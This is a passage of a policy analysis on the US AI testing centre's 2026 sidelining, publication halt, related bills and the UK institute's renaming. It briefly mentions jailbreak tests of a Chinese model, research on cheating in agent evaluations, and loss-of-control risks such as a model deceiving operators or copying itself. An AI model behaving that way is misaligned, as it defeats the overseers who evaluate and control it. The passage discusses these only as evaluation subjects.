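An unnamed department official told the press that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. If so, his departure is less alarming, but the only person meant to lead the centre for long in 2026 lasted four days. Bennet reported in July that Raman had been assessing candidates and that officials expected to name someone within weeks. In early November Raman was still filling in, while also running an agency whose budget the administration wants to halve.

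### The June order and the halt to publication

The centre's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provided for joint research and for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The announcement later disappeared from the government's website. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that White House officials had instructed the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order on model testing. On that account, the White House objected less to the agreements than to the centre announcing them before the president had decided on his own arrangements.

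The order Trump signed on June 2 invites AI companies to submit advanced models to the federal government for testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a slimmed-down order that relies on voluntary review instead of mandatory testing. The centre had done similar work by memorandum since 2024. The order also required the administration to write a framework for the tests. The White House met its deadline, but by early August it had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

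About a week after the signing, Hindustan Times, also citing unnamed people, reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The halt was reportedly temporary, with no end date.

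Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security considerations more weight in model evaluation, and some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control. The White House also left the centre out of a national-security memo it published in the same week as the order, although the memo's section on AI threats mentions security officials. Unlike the instruction to stop publishing, this omission can be confirmed in a public document.

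The reporting gives no reason for the halt beyond the order itself. There could be a decent one, since a public report on how well a model finds and exploits software flaws might help attackers, and Anthropic's Mythos models had made officials worry about that. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details, or waited for the company to fix a flaw before describing it, as happened with ChatGPT Agent. Stopping the assessments altogether also withholds results that would not help attackers, such as how a new model compares with its predecessor.

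People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times in June that the halt had put the centre's future at risk. A month later, Transformer described the centre as "sidelined" but not under threat. So far Transformer's assessment has been more accurate, since the centre has kept its appropriation and remit.

### The halt and Chinese models

As reported, the instruction covered model assessments in general, with no exception for foreign models. But on July 17, about five weeks later, NIST released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Z.ai had released the model only on June 16, so the report was not already in the queue when the halt began.

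CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware.) Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those comparisons imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in cyber. In May the centre had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

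GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models the centre had tested. But NIST warned that the tests covered only jailbreaks written as prompts, and that someone running an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. An office under orders to flatter American industry would be unlikely to report that a Chinese competitor was catching up and had comparatively good defences, so the report is decent evidence that nobody was rewriting the centre's results in July.

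Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in cybersecurity, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. The centre's comparison with Opus 4.6, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model, also gave the public, including companies considering GLM-5.2, a more modest estimate from a tester with no product to sell.

So the halt did not stop all reports on Chinese models, although it is unclear whether officials exempted them or approved this one separately. An exemption would fit the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish such evaluations. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad if it covers the whole period since June. Besides the GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST's news list in November included new guidance, issued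 under the centre's newest name, on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI systems.

The halt seems to have fallen mainly on assessments of American models. In autumn 2026 the centre's website had a report on how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, but no comparable new report on an American model. The missing reports are mostly ones the centre might have written about the models that came out that summer. Letting the centre publish on foreign competitors but not on domestic companies would come close to what Boswell calls substantiating use, though one report is too few to establish a pattern.

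### The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions

That summer the administration intervened in the release of three American models. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, according to MeriTalk. Mint describes a milder request to cut off people outside the country. Transformer calls the measure an export control formally imposed by the Commerce Department. The administration was gentler with OpenAI, which limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The officials later approved a wider release.

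In the Anthropic case the centre seems to have tested the technology beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, however, the outcome depended on a contest for influence among people the president listened to, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks (a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar) and several business leaders. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who gave their views on the response to Mythos, none of whom worked for the centre or NIST.

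Fall became involved the following Monday, when he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall's meetings may have influenced the terms. Transformer says only that the evaluations "seem" to have had little influence, and outsiders can rarely tell what influenced a decision made in private. For GPT-5.6 there is even less evidence, beyond Transformer's judgement that the centre was peripheral.

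Still, this weakens the claim that a kept body stays useful. Defenders usually mean that the body will remain able to do its work, and the centre had the staff and the access it needed and ran its tests in time. But nobody who made the decision had to read the results or respond to them. To change that, a law would have to require officials to obtain the centre's assessment before restricting a model, and to explain any departure from it. A larger budget would not have been enough, nor would a statute that merely declared the centre permanent.

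The centre can also be useful without influence over the White House, because a company can fix a flaw as soon as the testers report it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. This may be the strongest remaining argument for the testing, although it is hard to say how often such fixes still happen.

Without the centre, officials would have had to rely on what the companies told them or on the intelligence agencies. Those agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. So if the centre closed under this administration, its work would probably pass to bodies that publish less.

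On August 3 five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the restrictions. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will be cut off may turn to Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. They asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days and said that a proper testing process would need a statute. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the centre's missing reports to the same month, though Budd had raised the matter in June. The two complaints are connected, because customers could have judged whether the restrictions had a technical basis if the centre had published its assessments of Mythos and GPT-5.6.

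### Who defended the centre

OpenAI was the centre's most prominent defender. In a policy blueprint published in early June, it asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies, Hindustan Times reported. The accounts of OpenAI's private talks with officials come from unnamed people.

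OpenAI had an interest in keeping a civilian tester that could not delay its releases, and soon had to hold back GPT-5.6. Lehane could still be right about the quality of the testing, which OpenAI was well placed to judge.

Some administration officials also supported the centre, or were at least annoyed with Cairncross because the order overlapped with its work. Sacks did not defend the centre, and warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment no matter who ran the tests.

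Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. The usual answer is that a company can restrict or dismiss an evaluator it pays. Companies can also limit the centre's access, which is voluntary, but a company probably risks more by refusing the Commerce Department than by changing contractors, especially now that the department has shown it can cut off foreign users' access to a model.

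There is also plenty of work that companies don't have much reason to do for the public. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake made along the way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features a research post on cheating in agent evaluations, a related problem that the centre's staff have worked on. Work on methods like this attracts little political interest, and it may be the easiest part of the old institute to keep going under any government.

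### A second new name and a task force

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in non-statutory official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on September 30, the day after the order. CAISI became CAISSI during the autumn.

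The centre's web page still lists the six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The second renaming therefore left the remit unchanged, whereas the first came with a new one. The halt to publication mattered far more, but it changed neither the name nor the list of tasks, so anyone monitoring the centre through its official description would have missed it. The centre has now had three names in three years, so the name can't be worth much to a later government that inherits the centre.

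On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the president and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names other participants, citing a reported charter. The three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks is one of the outside participants. None of the people named comes from the centre or NIST.

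The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Under the reported charter, the force would also examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a duty would go further than anything the centre has been able to ask of companies.

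The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the president's science and technology advisers to study three areas of risk, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), on the conservative news site RedState. The areas are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The centre has tested for risks in the first two, so its data would be an obvious starting point, but it is not known whether the advisers will use it. Clayton said after the meeting that the force had set out a way to keep talking with the companies, but the centre's own page still describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government.

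This is layering, since the administration left the centre in place and added a new body with more senior members and much of the same remit. The centre's budget line and agreements can survive that indefinitely. But the centre can less easily claim to be where the government forms its judgement of AI models, and a later president who wanted to restore that role would also have to dismantle or redirect the new body.

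### Reporting to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The story relies on two former officials who knew of the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force.

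The centre's formal independence was always limited, because its acting director runs NIST and answers to a Commerce secretary chosen by the president. The June halt had already shown that a White House could suppress a finding without a new reporting line. The informal line would affect accountability more than independence, because Congress can ask Lutnick or Raman why a report did not appear, but it will struggle to question an official who has no written role.

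Some people argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The argument about prominence has some merit, because a direct line might at least put the centre's findings in front of decision-makers. The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had already asked Congress to raise the centre's funding to $27 million before anyone reported the new arrangement, and Congress has the final say on appropriations.

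Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the administration could alter the centre's findings or mute them to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He argues that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

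The halt in public reports is good evidence that the centre has been muted, but there is no documented case of an altered finding. The GLM-5.2 assessment is evidence against alteration, although it appeared months before anyone reported the new line. Altering findings would do more harm than withholding them, because a later government or a company could no longer trust the centre's records. Withheld findings keep some of their value, since a later government can release them.

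### What the staff kept and lost

Few staff are on record as having left or stayed. Burns and Fall left, and Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July. The Associated Press mentions other departures but doesn't say how many or who, so the size of the remaining team is unknown.

Staff who stayed into the summer kept their work. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times in June that the centre was still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies, which fits what Transformer heard a month later. Staff could also still produce the GLM-5.2 assessment and the guidance on incidents. But they could no longer publish what they found in American models, which had been the main way for outsiders to see that their work was good, and this was a real loss for researchers who could earn much more in industry.

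They also gave up some security. Former officials spoke to the Associated Press only anonymously because they feared consequences for colleagues still at the centre. The fear may be exaggerated, but a centre whose experts worry about reprisals may lose them before a friendlier government arrives, even if nobody cuts its budget.

### The incoming majority

Democrats take over the majority in Congress in January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, hopes they will pay more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats have said more about the task force than about the centre. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity, according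 to Hindustan Times.

Trahan has also supported the centre by working with Obernolte on a draft bill that would greatly increase its funding. The five senators who wrote in August wanted a testing process set out in law, which could give the centre a role or assign the work to someone else. None of this is a promise by the new majority to restore the centre.

The majority's powers are also limited. It can hold hearings, demand the withheld assessments and try to attach conditions to the centre's funding, such as requiring it to publish its results on American models within a fixed period. It cannot choose the centre's director or make the president's advisers heed the centre's tests, and Trump can veto a bill that attempts either. Until at least January 2029, Congress is therefore more likely to get the reports published than to make the White House take them into account.

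## Bills and company proposals that rely on the US centre

The weakest step in the argument that the centre gives false assurance is the last one, which claims that those who trust the centre will demand less scrutiny from everyone else. In 2025, OpenAI asked two governments to do roughly that, and in 2026 members of Congress drafted a bill that would enlarge the centre and restrict what states can do.

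### OpenAI's letters of 2025

In March 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute, Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. In a section on preemption (federal law overriding state law), he proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share knowledge and access with the federal government "in exchange for" relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps by "reimagining" the institute. Participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced ones. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

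So OpenAI did offer cooperation in place of state requirements, and Insurance Journal (2025) described the offer that way at the time. A company would have qualified by taking part. Lehane proposed no standard for its models, and no consequence if the government found a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway. A voluntary scheme has to give companies some reason to join, but he had already listed several besides relief from state requirements, such as classified intelligence about threats and an easier path to government contracts.

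Three months later, Lutnick gave the renamed centre several tasks that match OpenAI's list. Lehane had asked for a single "front door" to government, and the centre became industry's main point of contact there. It also took on testing foreign models for backdoors, which he had proposed. Lehane may have influenced the new remit, or both men may have drawn on ideas that were common in Washington that spring. Lutnick did not include relief from state law, because the Commerce Department had no power to grant it.

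On August 11, Lehane (2025) made a similar request to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. He wanted agreements with the US centre to count.

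The proposal's two options were not equivalent. Lehane described the European code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering, so accepting the code would have replaced one set of duties with a comparable one. An agreement with the centre, however, is voluntary and not legally binding. The centre tests models for national-security risks and does not check whether a company reports its accidents or follows its own safety plan. OpenAI had signed its agreement a year earlier, so under this proposal it would have complied with California's law from the first day, whatever the testers had found.

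*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack post by nomadsvagabonds, called the request regulatory arbitrage, which usually means shopping for the weakest rules. That seems fair to the federal option and rather less fair to the European one. Lehane's best argument was that federal testers have access to sensitive information and national-security expertise that a state lacks. This is true, but it supports having federal tests as well as state rules, because California doesn't need classified information to require a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident.

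### What California accepted

Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, seven weeks after the letter. The act, as the California Legislature passed it, requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

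The act lets a federal standard replace a state one, but only for reporting incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and if it fails to, it has broken California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

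An agreement with the centre would not qualify, because it is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The developer also has to meet the federal standard in practice. The centre could still usefully write guidance on reporting incidents, which California might accept. If that guidance were later weakened, the state would have to stop relying on it. This is close to an ideal protection against conversion, because it depends on what the federal standard requires, not on the name or reputation of the body that wrote it.

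California did drop another proposed requirement from SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits by outside firms, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, starting in 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow. The law firm Steptoe reports that the final law has no such requirement. An abolitionist would need evidence that legislators dropped the audits because the federal centre was already testing models, and none is on record. Industry opposition or worries about cost could explain the change just as well.

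OpenAI has since moved away from its 2025 position, at least in public. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* that the company suggested amending SB 53 and now backs "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework. It wants these laws to cover risk assessment, transparency, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The worry about the 2025 letters was nearly the opposite, though a company can benefit from either strict or lax rules.

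### Government testing in system cards

SB 53 also affects what the public learns about government tests. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may include these in its system card, the safety report it publishes with the model. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by stating that a government team had access to the model. The act does not separately require it to publish the team's findings.

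Access makes testing possible, but judging whether the testing was useful requires knowing what the testers tried, what they found and what the company changed. OpenAI supplied all of this in its September 2025 account of ChatGPT Agent. In his letter to Newsom a month earlier, Lehane said only that OpenAI had committed to working with the centre on evaluations, and he asked for relief from state law on that basis.

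The only government findings in the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable come from British testers, as Transformer noted, so they give a careful reader little reason to trust the American office. A hurried reader might remember only that "governments" had tested the models and be falsely reassured, but so far no legislator or regulator is known to have dropped a demand after reading a card.

The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of American models, so the companies' documents are now the main public record of its work on them. A sceptical legislator could ask the companies to attach the centre's own summary to each card, or to state that the centre declined to provide one.

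### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte has worked on two bills that would write the centre into law but differ in almost everything else. On June 4, 2026, he and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts at nearly 270 pages. The narrower AI Security and Innovation Act went through the House science committee three weeks later.

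| | Great American AI Act, June draft | AI Security and Innovation Act, committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST; the Commerce secretary may study a move |
| Money authorised | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–32 |
| Duties of large developers | Safety plans, release reports, incident reports and a licensed auditor | None; testing stays voluntary |
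| Power over companies | Licensing of the firms that audit them | No regulatory or enforcement power |
| State laws | Three-year preemption of laws aimed at developing AI models | No general preemption |
| Expiry | Centre's authorities end after three years | Whole section ends after five years |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office explains how the larger bill's audits would work. The centre would license private firms, called independent verification organisations. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one and give it enough access to check whether the developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The auditors would report to the centre, which could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. But Transformer points out that a developer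 would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations.

In return, states could not enforce laws specifically on the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and general laws and common-law claims would still apply. This is a better deal for the public than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal because it would replace state requirements with binding federal ones. Fines could reach $1 million a day, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists new duties on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and auditing alongside the preemption clause.

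The bargain depends heavily on the centre. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, and the auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. The threat of losing a licence would therefore be one of the few incentives for auditors to be honest. If the centre had the money but no permanent director, and the White House discouraged it from revoking licences, people would still find the phrase "federally licensed auditor" reassuring, and states would still be barred from passing tougher rules on development. According to the sponsors' summary, preemption ends on a set date, whether or not the centre is doing its job.

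This is the clearest opportunity for false assurance in any of these proposals. False assurance usually leads people to relax their demands, but here federal law would stop states from acting on their demands even if nobody felt reassured. The draft partly remedies this by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the audit reports and referrals of violations. They could learn of a problem without waiting for the centre to publish it, and could seek injunctions against a developer that broke the federal rules.

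Supporters of the draft gave reasons for preemption other than the quality of the centre's tests. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that a patchwork of fifty state laws could put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

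Opponents mostly objected to limiting the states' power to regulate AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected any preemption of state authority over AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake", because state lawmakers had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. His group had asked Congress to increase the centre's budget, so one can evidently support the centre without accepting it as a replacement for state law. Some conservatives objected too, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) noted.

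The centre has also played little part in the campaign for preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a July 2026 proposal by the Federal Trade Commission to treat some of those laws as impliedly preempted. Neither depended on the centre for its justification. The best example of a government relaxing its demands is Colorado, which weakened its AI law in May 2026. However, the state was facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department at the time, and nobody has produced evidence that the centre's existence influenced the decision.

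According to Transformer, the preemption clause had by July all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, which leaves very little time for a measure with opponents in both parties. The bill described in the report includes the draft's $100 million a year for the centre.

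### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The smaller bill has done better because it proposes less. The science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, but no floor vote had been reported by early December. Supporters on the committee stress that testing stays voluntary and that NIST keeps its non-regulatory role, according to the House Science Committee. The main dispute was over money. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him, according to FedScoop.

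According to Transformer, the $20 million comes from a House rule that stops a new bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits spending, and appropriators decide each year how much the centre gets. The $20 million is twice the 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the version of the bill that went before the members. They adopted at least two further amendments by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so the approved bill may differ in places. Under the substitute, the centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment, although people have described the bill as making the centre permanent. The Commerce secretary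 "may" study moving the centre out of NIST but would not have to. The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months, which would at least end the current vacancy.

Two clauses would write into law much of the secrecy that the centre's critics complain about. The first lets the director publish assessments but does not require it, so the June 2026 halt would have been legal under this bill. The second bars the centre from releasing information supplied by a company without that company's consent.

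A third clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information to regulate a company's related activities if the company gave that information to the centre. Defenders of such rules usually argue that companies share more when sharing can't hurt them, which is a strong argument when testing is voluntary. But if a company gave the centre an internal report on a dangerous flaw, and a state regulator later got the same report from a whistleblower, the company could argue that the regulator may not use it. It is unclear from the text whether that argument would succeed, or whether the centre's own test results count as information from the company.

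The clause is also hard to reconcile with Obernolte's case for the centre. In January he told a hearing that model evaluation was essential to creating "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", as MeriTalk reported. Under his bill, regulators could still use the centre's methods, but not the evidence a company had supplied about its own model. Kratsios, who supported codification at the same hearing, wanted the centre to focus on technical standards that would help AI spread through industry. A White House that shares his priorities could sign the bill and still let the centre's testing shrink.

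This bill is much less worrying as a source of false assurance than the Great American AI Act. It leaves state laws in place, and nobody on the committee is reported to have said that passing it would make other rules unnecessary. The risk is that members later treat it as all they need to do about AI safety, but so far those who worked on it have mostly complained that it does too little.

### The White House Accord

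In late September 2026 Trump also signed an accord with the leaders of AI companies that gives the centre no obvious role. He called the accord morally binding. According to iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, the companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor what their models can do, cooperate with independent auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. They have until the end of 2026 to set up the teams and hire the auditors. The White House says the companies want the committee, which will assess compliance with the accord, to meet by January 31, 2027.

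The Associated Press reported in November that Trump had described what he wanted as "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. It contrasted this with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars, share the data with the public and set national standards. Under the accord, companies would hire the testers themselves. The Great American AI Act would require auditors to have a licence from the centre, which they could lose. The reported terms of the accord include no equivalent.

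Government testers could still do three jobs alongside hired auditors. They could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests to check whether the auditors had missed anything. They could test for weapons risks that require classified knowledge, which Lehane thought states could not do. They could also examine Chinese models, whose developers have no reason to hire an American auditor. The centre has staff and methods for at least the last two jobs. It could do the first only if companies gave it the auditors' reports and the same access the auditors had, and the reported commitments do not require companies to do so.

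The accord could create false assurance on its own. People may trust an "independent committee" that the companies assembled, and a company could point to it when the new Congress considers binding rules in early 2027. This has not happened yet, and the auditors have barely had time to start. The risk would also be an odd reason to close the centre, since the accord's promises do not depend on the centre and would sound just as reassuring without it. If anything, a government team able to contradict the hired auditors in public would make false assurance less likely.

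### Writing publication and independence into the bills

The best reply to the abolitionist is that Congress could use the same bills to repair the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act already contains one useful repair, which would require the White House to include the centre's director in any process it convened on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials could still ignore the director's advice, but it would be harder for them to overlook the centre.

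Requiring publication would take only a small change to the bill. Congress could replace "may" with "shall", set a deadline for publishing after a model's release, and let the director withhold details that would help an attacker. The congressional committees could still receive the full version. The director's independence is harder to write into law. The bill requires the Commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director but sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so a White House that disliked a finding could still replace the director who published it. Requiring the secretary to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would be a modest improvement.

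These repairs do not strictly require the existing office. The bill orders the Commerce secretary to establish a centre within 60 days, which would work even if the present one had closed. But the office already has a team that could start publishing quickly and a coalition that supports it. Since Trump could veto the amended bill, Congress might do better to attach a publication duty to legislation that he wants. Even then, the law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any new AI law uncertain under divided government.

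State laws could be the other safeguard. On November 19 Trahan published a plan to revise the FRONTIER Act so that federal rules would set a minimum, Broadband Breakfast reported. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override weaker laws. If the federal centre then failed, states could still demand more, so legislators could support the centre without relying on it entirely. States may well use that freedom, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

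## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The American bills try to protect the US centre by writing it into law. Britain's institute has no founding statute either, and the government changed its name and remit in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick did the same to the US centre. But the British institute still publishes, and in November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister in a public letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

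### The remit before and after

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023 out of an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.) The institute's early evaluations would cover four areas:

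- how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons
- harm to society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- how well a model's safeguards hold up against people trying to break them
- loss of control, for example if a model deceives its operators, copies itself or adapts to their attempts to intervene

The institute would not regulate anyone, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

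A Labour government inherited the AI Safety Institute in 2024. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also promised closer work with the Defence Ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, although the institute's founding paper had already said it would draw on defence and security experts.

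Dropping freedom of speech changed little because it was never one of the four areas, but bias was part of one. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government had promised in 2023 to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Matt Clifford, who worked on that year's AI safety summit, told MPs he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

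The institute kept the other three areas. Loss of control is the most telling, because anyone who took "security" to mean protection from hackers and terrorists would have expected the institute to drop it. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. Lutnick's request that the American centre concentrate on demonstrable risks left it unclear whether that centre would work on loss of control.

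Kyle did not ask the institute to promote British industry either. When Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the institute, it left two of the taskforce's other jobs with policy officials in DSIT: finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability. In February 2025 a separate Sovereign AI unit negotiated an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The separation is imperfect, because Kyle announced that agreement in the same press release as the renaming, and a minister who is courting a company may not welcome a finding that its model is dangerous. But unlike the American centre's staff, the institute's staff don't have to argue against regulation of the companies they test.

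This was a mild conversion by the definition used here. The government narrowed the institute's purposes and shifted their emphasis, but most of the original work stayed within the new remit.

### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, then told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said much the same. This fairly describes most of the testing, but "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding paper or the institute's early hiring. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. His appointment suggests that this work was part of the institute's remit.

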